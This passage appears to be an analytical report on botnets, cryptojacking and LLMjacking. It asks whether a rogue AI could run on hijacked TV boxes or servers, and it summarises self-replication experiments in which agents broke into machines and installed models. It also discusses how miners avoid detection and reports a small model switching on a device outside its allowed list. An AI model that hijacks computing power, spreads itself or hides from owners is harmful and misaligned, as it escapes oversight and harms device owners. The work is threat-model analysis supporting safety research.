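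Complaints to a hosting company achieve little when it uses hacked machines it doesn't own, but the real owner can remove any of them without warning. For this reason, Trend Micro found, criminals typically use hacked machines for short jobs, such as sending spam, scanning the internet and relaying traffic. Devices stayed in the Raptor Train botnet for 17 days on average, while most of MaxiDed's servers ran for a full lease of one to three months.

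A botnet sometimes recovers quickly because its computers are still infected. By early 2023, about six months after 911 S5 closed, its infected computers were supporting CloudRouter. Emotet's operators, who had lost most of their machines, needed almost a year to recover. Replacing a rented server is much faster, as MaxiDed's customers found. But a purpose-built site is hard to replace, since its owner would have to find another building and customers who trusted it.

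The botnet's strongest advantage is that no government can order a million households in a hundred countries to switch off their routers. German police, by contrast, closed the CyberBunker with a single raid. But this advantage protects only the bots, not the other things a botnet depends on. QTFY's platforms stopped working when American authorities seized a set of domain names, and Emotet's new infections collapsed after Microsoft changed one setting in Office.

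Protectors also want something in return. Evil Corp had to spy for the Russian state, and other gangs pay bribes or avoid profitable victims. The owner of a hijacked router asks for nothing, but the botnet's operator may still owe money or favors to whoever protects him.

### Whether a botnet outlasts a haven

The best evidence that a botnet can outlast a physical haven is Sality, whose operator kept control of it from 2003 until August 2026. Few criminal businesses last 23 years. MaxiDed sold abuse-tolerant hosting for about seven years and the CyberBunker lasted six, and each ended in a day once a government acted. Conficker was still on hundreds of thousands of machines ten years after its operators stopped using it. A country can also stop being a haven when its politics change. Much of the criminal economy that the FBI was pursuing in 2010 was in Ukraine, but Ukrainian police later helped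 seize GameOver Zeus's servers and arrested two people who managed Emotet's servers.

Havens have outlasted most of the botnets run from them. GameOver Zeus lasted less than three years, and Bogachev has been free for more than twelve years since losing it. Yakubets, a criminal since about 2007, worked with the gangs behind Jabber Zeus and GameOver Zeus, then built the Dridex botnet and a series of ransomware programs. He is also still free. Volosovik's hosting business lasted longer than nearly all of the botnets in the earlier sections.

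Much of the disagreement over how long botnets last comes from what people count as survival. Conficker's infections persisted, but for most of that time nobody could use them. If survival means that an operator can still give orders, Sality is unusual in having lasted, and a criminal in a tolerant country usually outlasts the botnet. That advantage depends on there being a person to shelter, and with a rogue AI there would not be one.

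Both sides also rely on cases that became famous because they lasted. Nobody has a good count of the small botnets and hosting companies that disappeared within months, so we can't say which typically lasts longer.

### Why operators use both

Most operators don't have to choose between hijacked devices and rented servers. 911 S5 and QTFY both combined the two. Intel 471 reports that one bulletproof host, whost, worked for Bogachev, whose botnet needed servers behind its bots. Another, ccweb, used a fast-flux network to host campaigns for the LockBit and Conti gangs. A newer service, LuxProxy, sells both household and data-centre connections.

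Operators put the parts that are hard to replace, such as databases, signing keys and management servers, where they expect to keep them. They use hijacked devices for the exposed work, where losing a few hundred a day hardly matters. The operators themselves live somewhere safe if they can. Each part makes the others more valuable, so bulletproof hosting sellers and botnet operators are each other's customers more than competitors.

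Botnets and havens don't seem to be simple alternatives, where pressure on one pushes operators into the other. There are some signs of such a shift. After Microsoft disabled most of TrickBot's servers in 2020, the botnet still had a few on hijacked devices. But when the makers of GameOver Zeus lost their peer-to-peer network, they went back to central servers instead of dispersing control further.

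The more a botnet depends on its servers, the more damage seizing them does, because the bots are worth little to an operator who can't reach them.

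## What cryptojacking shows about stealing computing power

Most of the botnets described so far made money from addresses, passwords or access to company networks, and used very little of the bots' processing power. Cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without consent, makes money from that processing power. It gives the best evidence of how much computing an operator can get out of hijacked machines, because payment records show what the machines earned.

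### How mining turns guesses into money

Computers called miners record a cryptocurrency's transactions in a shared ledger, adding them in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner combines it with a trial number, runs the result through a fixed calculation and checks whether the output is below a target. If not, it tries another number. The first miner to succeed gets a reward in new coins.

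A single home computer would hardly ever win, so miners join pools. The pool sends each machine the current puzzle, and the machine sends back any guess that meets a much easier target. These near misses prove how much work it has done. When one member solves the real puzzle, the pool divides the reward *R* among them all. If the whole pool makes *H* guesses a second and one machine makes *h* of them, that machine earns about

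*R* × *h*/*H*

A botnet's income therefore depends only on its total number of guesses. Ten machines making 100 guesses a second each earn as much as one machine making 1,000, and a machine that is on for half the day earns half as much as it would running all day. No machine has to wait for another. If an owner switches a computer off, the operator loses its future guesses but keeps the credit for its past ones. The machines also need very little bandwidth, since they receive a new puzzle every couple of minutes and send back short answers.

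### Why criminals mine Monero

Criminals first mined Bitcoin, but manufacturers then developed chips that only mine Bitcoin, and ordinary computers could no longer compete. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes how these manufacturers built large mining farms of their own. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) searched Bitcoin mining pools for wallets from malware and found total earnings of less than $5,000.

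Monero, a currency launched in 2014, uses a mining puzzle that needs memory as well as processing power, which removes much of the advantage of specialised chips. Its developers also changed the puzzle from time to time, so that a chip built for one version would be useless for the next. In late 2019 they adopted RandomX, a puzzle designed to suit ordinary processors. Monero also hides who has paid whom, which makes the proceeds hard to trace.

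Efficient mining with RandomX takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which most routers and cameras don't have. Many of the devices that work well as proxies therefore can't efficiently do even this unusually undemanding kind of computing.

### How much the malware has mined

Mining malware has to include a wallet address or some other identifier so that the pool can pay the operator. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used these identifiers to measure the trade. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to early 2019 and found that 1.2 million were miners or programs that supported them. They extracted the wallets and pools by examining the code and running it in isolation. They then looked up how much the pools had paid each wallet, and treated samples that shared a wallet, a server or a parent program as part of the same campaign.

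Researchers found 2,235 malware campaigns that had together mined about 741,000 Monero coins, or 4.37 per cent of all the Monero in circulation. The total is a minimum because one popular pool, Minergate, did not publish its payments, and nearly 5,000 of the accounts found in the malware were with that pool.

The researchers put the value at about $58 million, but that figure is less certain because nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins, and the price changed enormously over the period. One campaign mined 42,069 coins, worth about $323,000 when the pools paid them out, while another mined about half as many, worth $5 million.

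The ten largest campaigns mined 60 per cent of the coins, and the largest of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined 22 per cent of all the coins. Another 2,013 campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins each, worth less than about $5,400 at the average price the researchers used.

$58 million over four and a half years is not much for stolen computing on this scale. Investigators linked the Qakbot loader alone to about the same amount in ransoms over a year and a half.

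### What one machine earns

Smominru, a Monero botnet that began in 2017 or earlier, spread through a flaw in Windows. In early 2018 the security company Proofpoint and its partners redirected some of its traffic to a sinkhole and counted more than 526,000 infected machines, most of them probably servers. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* reports that they were mining about 24 coins a day, then worth $8,500. Each machine therefore earned

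$8,500 ÷ 526,000 ≈ $0.016 a day

The operator earned 1.6 cents a day from each computer, or about $6 a year. If mining made a computer draw an extra 50 watts, and electricity cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, the owner would pay 18 cents a day for the extra electricity, about eleven times what the operator earned. Mining on such machines is therefore profitable only for someone who doesn't pay for the electricity.

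A working machine probably earned more than this, because the 526,000 would not all have been mining at once. If only a quarter were mining at any time, each working machine would have earned about 6 cents a day.

Another Monero botnet, Bondnet, shows how much the choice of machines matters. Akamai reports that about 2,000 Bondnet machines, with a total of 12,000 processor cores, contacted the operator each day and earned him around $1,000 a day. That is 50 cents per machine, or about 8 cents per core. Bondnet had broken into more than 15,000 machines in all, and the average across all of them was only 7 cents per machine. Differences in the price of Monero also affect the comparison, but a few thousand good servers can clearly earn a large part of what half a million mixed machines do.

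### What stops a mining campaign

Proofpoint asked MineXMR, the mining pool that the Smominru botnet was using, to ban the botnet's wallet, and the pool did so several days later. The operators registered new domains and kept mining in the same pool with a new wallet, although they seem to have lost control of a third of the botnet. Smominru infected 90,000 machines in August 2019, according to SecurityWeek.

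Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil also reported wallets to the pools, with similar results. Some pools refused to act, and MineXMR banned only wallets with a large number of connections. Botnet operators can avoid this ban by sending the bots' work through a proxy, so that the bots appear to the pool as one powerful machine instead of thousands of weak ones. Freebuf's operator moved to another pool after losing two wallets.

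Changes to Monero's puzzle seem to have done more damage. After each change, pools rejected answers from bots with old software, so the operator had to update every bot. Only 28 per cent of campaigns were still active after the change in April 2018, 11 per cent after the one that October and 3.5 per cent after the one in March 2019. Many would have ended anyway, since 63 per cent of campaigns lasted less than a year. Operators also had only weeks to respond to the last change before the study ended. Still, the timing suggests that many operators could not or would not update their bots. Abandoned miners kept using victims' electricity but earned nothing.

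### From home computers to cloud accounts

Smominru already relied mainly on servers, which run all day, often with no one sitting in front of them. A stolen cloud account is more useful to criminals than a hijacked server because it lets them start new machines as well as use existing ones. Many companies also run their programs in containers, packages that a cloud system can copy onto more machines automatically, so a criminal who controls that system can get a lot of computing power at once. An early Google report on cloud threats found that 86 per cent of the compromised machines it examined on Google's cloud were mining cryptocurrency, according to Digital Money Box's *Google Alerts Users About Malicious Actors Using Cloud for Cryptocurrency Mining*.

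These attacks now begin soon after a flaw becomes public. In December 2025, several groups were installing miners through a flaw called React2Shell within 48 hours of its disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds*.

Servers that run AI software are attractive to cryptojackers because some have graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once and can mine some cryptocurrencies much faster than an ordinary processor. Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* describes an intruder who installed two miners on one server, one for each kind of processor.

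### PoeLLM

PoeLLM is malware that has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, most of them in the United States and Western Europe. Black Lotus Labs published its findings on the malware in October. Most victims seem to have been running outdated versions of AI software such as Ollama, which runs language models on the owner's own machine, and LiteLLM, which passes requests to models that other companies run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, a fix had been available since April for the flaw that probably let the malware into LiteLLM.

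The bots find their command server through a poem called "On the Nature of Connection" that the operator posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the poem and uses a built-in dictionary to convert each one to a number (Markovic, 2026, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*). The four numbers form the server's internet address. The operator can move the botnet to a new server just by changing the words, and had done so 11 times by October.

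Servers infected with the PoeLLM malware mine cryptocurrency and search for more victims. In *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026), Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs says the malware could also let its operator abuse AI models on the victims' servers, but the researchers had not established that this had happened. As far as anyone knows, the operator took over thousands of servers with AI software on them and used them mainly to mine. A LiteLLM server doesn't need a powerful processor, because the models run elsewhere, but it may hold the passwords to paid AI accounts. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders who broke into LiteLLM servers, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

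A similar backdoor, with its poems on the text-sharing site Pastebin, was still in use at the start of December. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's Claude model, found that recent versions make Ollama servers download a fake AI model that installs a miner. The malware also installs a program that removes rival miners, since two miners on one machine have to share its processor.

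### Stealing access to AI models

Stealing access to an AI model can be worth far more than mining on the same victim's machines. AI companies charge business customers by the token, and a customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters. Anyone who gets the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Criminals find keys in code that programmers have carelessly made public, or steal the credentials to a company's cloud account and switch on AI services that the company has never used. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking, after large language models.

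The trade has grown quickly since researchers first documented it in mid-2024. On one day that July, attackers made more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's AI service, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over 100000 day*. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, covers incidents investigated by its Mandiant security business. In one of them, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, according to Sugue (2026) in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some organisations' charges reached $1 million before they cut off access, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

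The thieves often resell the access through services that combine many stolen keys. Tredger (2026), in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, describes one that offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. One customer brings in $2 a day, as much as about 120 Smominru machines did. The thieves earn less than the victims lose, because the customers would not have paid full price. But $60 a month is a good return on little more than a stolen password, and Google expects criminals to favour this kind of theft over cryptojacking.

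Some criminals look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet without a password. Pillar Security set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. The attack campaign had separate groups for finding servers, testing them and selling access.

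### How victims notice, and how long the theft lasts

A computer mining at full power gets hot, runs its fan loudly and responds slowly. Akamai notes that an alert technician can spot this without special tools. Many of Smominru's victims were small servers with one to four processor cores, and mining left most of them unusable, according to Nuspire.

Careful operators give up some computing power to stay hidden. Some malware mines only when the computer is idle, or stops when the owner opens the program that displays processor load. Malware with full control of a machine can also falsify the load readings. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil therefore suggest measuring from outside the machine, for example with smart electricity meters, which the malware cannot alter.

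Their results show that mining can continue for years despite these signs. Of the 15 campaigns that mined more than 10,000 coins, eight lasted four years or more. Individual machines may have stayed infected for much less time, because operators can replace them or infect them again. Smominru reinfected a quarter of its victims, according to Schick (2019).

The clearest warning that someone is stealing cloud computing power is usually a jump in the victim's bill. A company that notices can cancel the stolen credentials in minutes, and a spending cap can stop the theft automatically. Thieves try to avoid being caught this way. One attacker Mandiant investigated kept creating and deleting temporary accounts while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

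Even expensive theft can go on for some time if nobody checks. Attackers used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to consume $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026). That averages $29,000 a day, more than three times the daily earnings of Smominru's half a million machines. But the best mining campaigns lasted for years. An operator who takes a few cents a day from each victim gives them little reason to investigate, whereas taking thousands of dollars from a single victim is likely to provoke a response once the bill arrives.

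### What carries over to AI workloads

Cryptojacking shows that people can steal computing power on a large scale for years, and that a few strong machines are worth more than many weak ones. Both lessons should apply to AI, the second probably even more strongly, because a language model needs far more memory than a miner, and machines running one model together have to exchange data constantly. So although a botnet's total processing power determines its mining income, it is a poor guide to whether the botnet could run a large model.

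Running a model also puts a heavy load on a processor, so owners could notice it in the same ways. Slowing down to avoid attention would be a bigger problem for an AI system than for a miner, because any task that depends on the model's output has to wait, while a miner that pauses only loses a few guesses. On a server that already runs AI software, however, the extra work would look much like the owner's own. OpsMatters' *What Is LLMjacking?* (2026) makes this point about stolen model access, which can be harder to detect than mining because it blends in with normal use.

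A rogue AI running its own weights on a hijacked server would avoid some of the obstacles that miners face. A miner needs a pool to pay it and a currency network to accept its answers, so a ban from the pool or a change to the network's mining puzzle can make working bots worthless. The AI would need no such approval, because it could use the output directly.

Stolen API keys are a much weaker substitute for hardware. The model's provider still runs it on its own machines and can monitor requests and cancel the key, and the thief never gets the weights. Stolen cloud credentials can be more useful because some let the thief start machines with graphics processors. Muncaster lists this among the aims of these attacks. The thief could then run any weights that fit on those machines until the account's owner noticed the cost.

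Mining could also help an AI system indirectly, by turning scattered computing power into money. If a graphics processor in a data centre rented for $3 an hour, Smominru's $8,500 a day would have paid for about 118 of them running around the clock. These processors would run a large model far better than the half a million machines that earned the money, but the rental company could switch them off.

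## What it takes to run an AI model on hijacked devices

A botnet of half a million weak machines can mine cryptocurrency because each machine works independently. A language model is harder to divide up. It may be too large for any single hijacked device, and it produces text through a long series of calculations that must happen in order.

### How much memory a model needs

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the processor combines the text so far with the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers. In the simplest kind of model, it uses all of them. It then adds the new token to the text and goes through the weights again.

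The speed therefore depends largely on how fast the processor can read the weights. Suppose they take up 13 gigabytes. Memory that supplies 10 gigabytes a second would allow one token every 1.3 seconds, while cheap storage that supplies 100 megabytes a second would take more than two minutes for each. This is why the weights have to be in a device's working memory and not just on its disk. The memory they fill is

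memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 26 billion parameters takes up 52 gigabytes of memory in a common format that uses 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts this to 13 gigabytes but usually makes the model slightly worse. Even at 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes. Graphics processors in data centres commonly have 80 gigabytes each, so the operator would need at least seven to hold the weights alone. Some of the leading companies' models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

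The formula gives a minimum, because a running model also needs memory for its software and for the text it is working on. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a 4-bit model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer. The file was 768 megabytes, rather than the 500 the formula gives, and memory use peaked at about 1.3 gigabytes. A version with 4 billion parameters would have needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 of its 4 gigabytes free.

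Some models don't use all their weights for every token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a free model from Google, has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, so it runs much faster than it would if it used them all. The 4 billion it uses change from token to token, so the rest still have to be quickly accessible. *turbo-fieldfare*, a software project by drumih, runs this model in about 2 gigabytes of memory on Apple laptops, presumably by fetching weights from the laptop's storage as needed. That would work much less well on a television box, which has far slower storage.

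### Splitting a model across devices

A model is built in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. If no device can hold the whole model, an operator can give each device a few successive layers. Each device runs its layers and sends the result to the next device. The last device produces a token and sends it back to the first, which can't start on the next token without it.

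The results that pass between devices are small, typically a few kilobytes, so a home connection can carry them easily. The delay is a bigger problem, because every token has to go all the way round before the next can begin. If there are *n* devices, each message takes *d* seconds to arrive and the devices spend *c* seconds calculating in total, the speed is

tokens per second = 1/(*nd* + *c*)

With 15 devices and a 50-millisecond delay for each message between them, the messages alone take 0.75 seconds per token. The group could not generate more than about 1.3 tokens a second for one stream of text, even with infinitely fast processors.

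More devices provide more memory but also add delay. The table shows this effect for models of different sizes, assuming 4-bit weights, 3 gigabytes of free memory on each television box and a delay of 50 milliseconds between boxes.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Fewest boxes | Network delay per token | Fewest 80 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 1 | None | 1 |
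| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 2 | 0.1 seconds | 1 |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 5 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 21 | About 1 second | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 167 | About 8 seconds | 7 |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 834 | About 42 seconds | 32 |

A trillion-parameter model spread over 167 homes could therefore produce at most about 10,000 tokens a day, before counting any time for calculation.

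Data centres often split each layer across several processors, which then work on the same token at once. This requires far more messages. A model with 30 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend 3 seconds per token waiting for 60 messages, at 50 milliseconds each. Delays inside one building are so short that this hardly matters.

A chain of devices can produce more if the operator gives it several texts at once, because the first device can start on a new text while the second works on the previous one. With 15 devices, this could in theory raise total output fifteenfold, but no single text would finish any sooner. The method therefore suits many small, independent jobs better than one long problem.

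Every device in the chain also has to be working. If 15 devices are each on 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all 15 are on at once only 46 per cent of the time. Devices stayed in the Raptor Train botnet for 17 days on average, and at that rate a group of 15 would lose one about every 27 hours. Spare devices holding the same layers could take over, but then each copy of the model would need more devices. Without a spare, a replacement could download its share of a 13-gigabyte model in about six minutes over a 20-megabit-per-second connection, but the whole model would take almost an hour and a half.

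### Fifteen television boxes

The best test of this on real household hardware comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether small models could run on cheap devices and spread between them without human help. For one experiment, they bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, so they put a few of the model's layers on each box.

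The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. They ran Gemma 4 26B-A4B, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), and Nolan also describes the model as a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Гоменюк's *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства* (2026) attributes the speed to GLM-5.2, a much larger Chinese model, but the researchers used that model in a separate test.

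At 0.39 tokens a second, each token took about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box. The boxes were presumably on one local network, where messages arrive within a few milliseconds, so slow processors probably caused most of the wait. Putting the same boxes in 15 homes, with 50 milliseconds between them, would have raised the time per token to about 3.3 seconds and cut the speed to 0.30 tokens a second, so distance is not the main limit for hardware this weak.

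### What 34,000 tokens a day could support

At 0.39 tokens a second, a model would produce about 34,000 tokens a day, or roughly 25,000 English words. That is too slow for conversation, since a 200-token reply would take eight and a half minutes, but it would be enough for about a hundred short emails or several short programs a day.

An AI agent would get less done than this suggests. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by giving commands to a computer and reading the results. It usually writes out its reasoning before it acts, and one difficult problem can take tens of thousands of tokens. It also has to read error messages and documents, although reading is faster than writing because the processor can handle many tokens at once. Saxton's board read about 37 tokens a second and wrote about 13.

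But a slow model doesn't have to do everything itself. It could spend an hour writing a program to search for vulnerable devices, and the machine would then run that program at normal speed. The model could plausibly manage a botnet this way if it only had to make a few dozen decisions a day, but it would do badly against defenders who changed their methods every hour.

A single old server can run the model much faster than the television boxes. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran the same model at 8 bits per parameter on a used server with no graphics processor. The server cost less than $300 and produced about 5.2 tokens a second, or 450,000 a day. It was 13 times as fast as the television boxes, which together cost about $825. Someone choosing which devices to hijack would therefore have good reason to prefer one forgotten office server to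 many television boxes.

### Whether a small model could install itself

Running on hijacked boxes is not enough for a rogue AI if a person has to set up each group. Zhou and Freeman divided the process of spreading into four stages:

1. Find other devices on the network.
2. Break into one.
3. Get a model running on it.
4. Continue from there to the next.

They tested the third stage separately because it demands a lot of judgement. The model has to choose software that suits an unfamiliar chip, find versions that work together and deal with any errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine kinds of hardware, which ranged from a small hobbyist board to a powerful gaming graphics card. It installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, according to 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026).

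When each new copy of Qwen3.5-9B could inherit code, software and short notes from the one before, the success rate at setting up a model rose over six generations from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. Some of this probably came from reusing software that already worked, so the gain might be smaller if every new device were of a different kind. Letting the small models query a more capable one for help made little difference, because they often couldn't identify the right questions.

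To test the whole process, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, on a network closed off from the internet. They started an AI agent on one and told it to spread. Of the open-weight models they tested (models whose weights anyone can download), only GLM-5.2 completed all the steps, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

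GLM-5.2 again installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself, so the study did not produce a model that could spread its own weights through television boxes. 爱范儿 explains that the models that could complete the process were too large for the devices, and those that fit were not yet capable enough.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to the study's headline claim. According to Nolan, he complained that the researchers launched the agents with their own software and told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote. This is fair criticism of the final test as evidence of present danger, and the researchers made some of the same points. Saxton reports that they wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," and called the results an upper bound because the machines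 had no passwords.

The missing passwords are more realistic than they sound, however. Many cheap Android boxes leave the same debugging connection open, and the Kimwolf botnet spread largely through it. The bigger limitation is that the boxes and the spreading were tested in separate experiments. The spreading was tested on cloud computers, where an agent doesn't have to work within 4 gigabytes of memory or wait nearly three seconds for each token.

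Zhou and Freeman combined the speed of the real boxes with the amount of computing the set-up task had needed, and calculated that Qwen3.5-9B would take about 28 to 51 hours to install a model on one new target. The number of copies would therefore double every few days at best. At one doubling every two days, a single copy could become 130,000 in about five weeks, but only if vulnerable devices were plentiful and nobody removed any copies. By comparison, Conficker went from almost nothing to 115,000 attempted break-ins an hour in less than a day.

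Spreading and running the model would also leave traces. Each new copy involves sending several gigabytes of weights, and devices in different homes that run parts of one model constantly send each other messages. A television box normally downloads far more than it uploads, so an internet provider that looked for unusual uploads could probably find this traffic.

### How small capable models have become

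A year before the Anthropic study, Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, described an experiment with malware driven by a model on the victim's own computer. The developer said the malware would work only on high-end workstations and new PCs with AI chips.

Models have since become more capable for their size. In June 2026 Google released a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that came close to the 26-billion version on benchmarks (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*). Stored at 4 bits each, its weights need 6 gigabytes, so it would fit on two television boxes instead of five. Google's smallest Gemma 4 model comes as a 3.11-gigabyte package for its Pixel phones (Stegmüller, *Lokales KI-Modell*), just over what Saxton's board had free.

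Very small models already run quickly on very cheap hardware, but they aren't reliable. Saxton's 1-billion-parameter model wrote faster than most people read and passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the checks it failed, it was told to control only three listed devices and refuse all other requests. When Saxton asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model issued a command to switch it on. A mistake like that would be a serious problem for an AI trying to stay hidden in someone else's network.

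Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. That rate was 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecast's weak point is that a higher overall score may not mean a model can carry out many steps in sequence, which is where the small models failed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. It tested two successive Qwen models with 35 billion parameters on a similar task. The older model never completed it, while the newer one did so in 13 per cent of attempts.

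### What a whole botnet would add up to

Kimwolf had more than 2 million devices at its peak. If each group of 15 ran one copy of a model, the botnet would run about 133,000 copies. According to 爱范儿, Zhou and Freeman estimated that the devices' total computing power would equal that of about 40 H100s, which are graphics processors for data centres. By that estimate, one H100 would have as much computing power as about 50,000 television boxes. Smominru's mining income could have rented almost three times as many H100s.

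Nobody could switch off all 133,000 copies on the television boxes at once, and the copies could send emails or look for vulnerable devices in parallel. But each copy would be a small, slow model. Combining them would not produce the abilities of a model 40 times the size, because the delays between homes prevent the boxes from running such a model at a useful speed. The estimate also assumes that all 2 million devices are on at the same time, but the Torpig botnet typically had only about a quarter of its machines online.

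### Servers with graphics processors

A rogue AI could match the computing power of the whole Kimwolf botnet by hijacking 40 servers that each had a processor as powerful as an H100. For comparison, the PoeLLM malware infected 3,400 servers, 85 times as many. A single such processor can also run a fairly capable model. In experiments where AI agents copied themselves from server to server, Air and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and a 122-billion-parameter model on two.

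Outsiders can reach far more AI servers than PoeLLM has infected. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported that about 175,000 machines in 130 countries were running the AI program Ollama and would accept connections from anyone. Many were probably ordinary PCs or small rented servers, and the count may include some more than once. But even one powerful processor for every 4,400 machines would add up to about 40. The count does not show how many of the machines have enough memory for a large model.

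Some owners watch their machines more closely than others. Someone who leaves a server open to the whole internet probably doesn't often check what it is doing, and some cryptojacking campaigns lasted for years. A company that has paid tens of thousands of dollars for a processor, or rents one by the hour, has more reason to check.

A hijacker's model would also be harder to hide than a cryptocurrency miner. The model's weights have to stay loaded while it is in use, and if they fill most of an 80-gigabyte processor's memory, the owner's model may fail to load. The owner would probably investigate the same day. An intruder could avoid this by using whatever model the owner has already loaded, but would then depend on the owner's choice. The safest machines to hijack would be those that stand idle for long periods, but probably few do, because they are so expensive.

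Large models are much less suited to this kind of theft. A trillion-parameter model needs at least seven 80-gigabyte processors with fast connections between them. Most such machines are in data centres, where the operator sees unusual loads and can cut the power. A small model could run on many more machines, including home and office computers with a single graphics card, but it would be less able to stay hidden on them.

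### Training across scattered machines

A rogue AI might also want to improve itself by further training, which changes its weights. Training takes far more memory than running a model, because the software usually keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 416 gigabytes for a model with 26 billion parameters.

In ordinary training, each machine works on different text and also has to share its proposed changes to all the weights after every step. For the same model, at 2 bytes per parameter, those changes take up 52 gigabytes. A home connection uploading 20 megabits a second would need almost six hours to send them, and training can take many thousands of steps.

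Researchers have found ways to train models on machines that communicate much less often. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In DeepMind's experiments, this cut communication by a factor of 500 with little or no loss of quality. The company Prime Intellect used a version of the method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents.

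Those machines were unlike a botnet's, because each site had eight H100s and an owner who had agreed to take part. Low-communication training still requires each site to hold a full copy of the model, either on one machine or across several with fast links between them, and to stay online long enough to finish its steps. It also relies on participants to send honest results. Defenders who had found some of the hijacked machines could send false results, much as they send false addresses to peer-to-peer botnets, and a few bad updates could damage the model for every other machine. Making small adjustments to a small model is more realistic, since a single good graphics processor can do it alone.

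## AI agents that spread by breaking into machines

Even if a model is small enough to run on a hijacked server, someone still has to break into the server and install it. Two experiments published in May and June 2026 tested whether an AI agent could do both without human help. That summer, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computers during tests.

### Capability and propensity

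An AI has the capability to spread if it can copy itself to other machines when told to, and the propensity if it tries to do so without being told. A criminal needs only a capable model, because he can give the order himself, but a rogue AI needs both. Air and colleagues divide capability into breaking into a machine and copying over everything the AI needs to keep running there, including its weights, its instructions and its harness (the software that lets a model give commands to a computer).

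Two earlier studies tested parts of the process, but neither asked a model to break into a machine and then install itself there. In 2025 Pan and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy of itself there in 70 per cent of attempts. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published the same year, separately measured skills such as obtaining computers, copying weights and avoiding removal. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries.

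The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that scores on such tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, developers gave the ability being tested less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a category that does not hold up releases.

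### A model that copied itself across four countries

Air and colleagues put an agent on one server and told it to break into another, which ran a web application with a deliberate flaw. The agent then had to install a working model and harness on the second server. The table shows how many runs reached each of the eight milestones the researchers recorded, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

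| Milestone | Qwen3.6-27B (48 runs) | Claude Opus 4 (36 runs) | Claude Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
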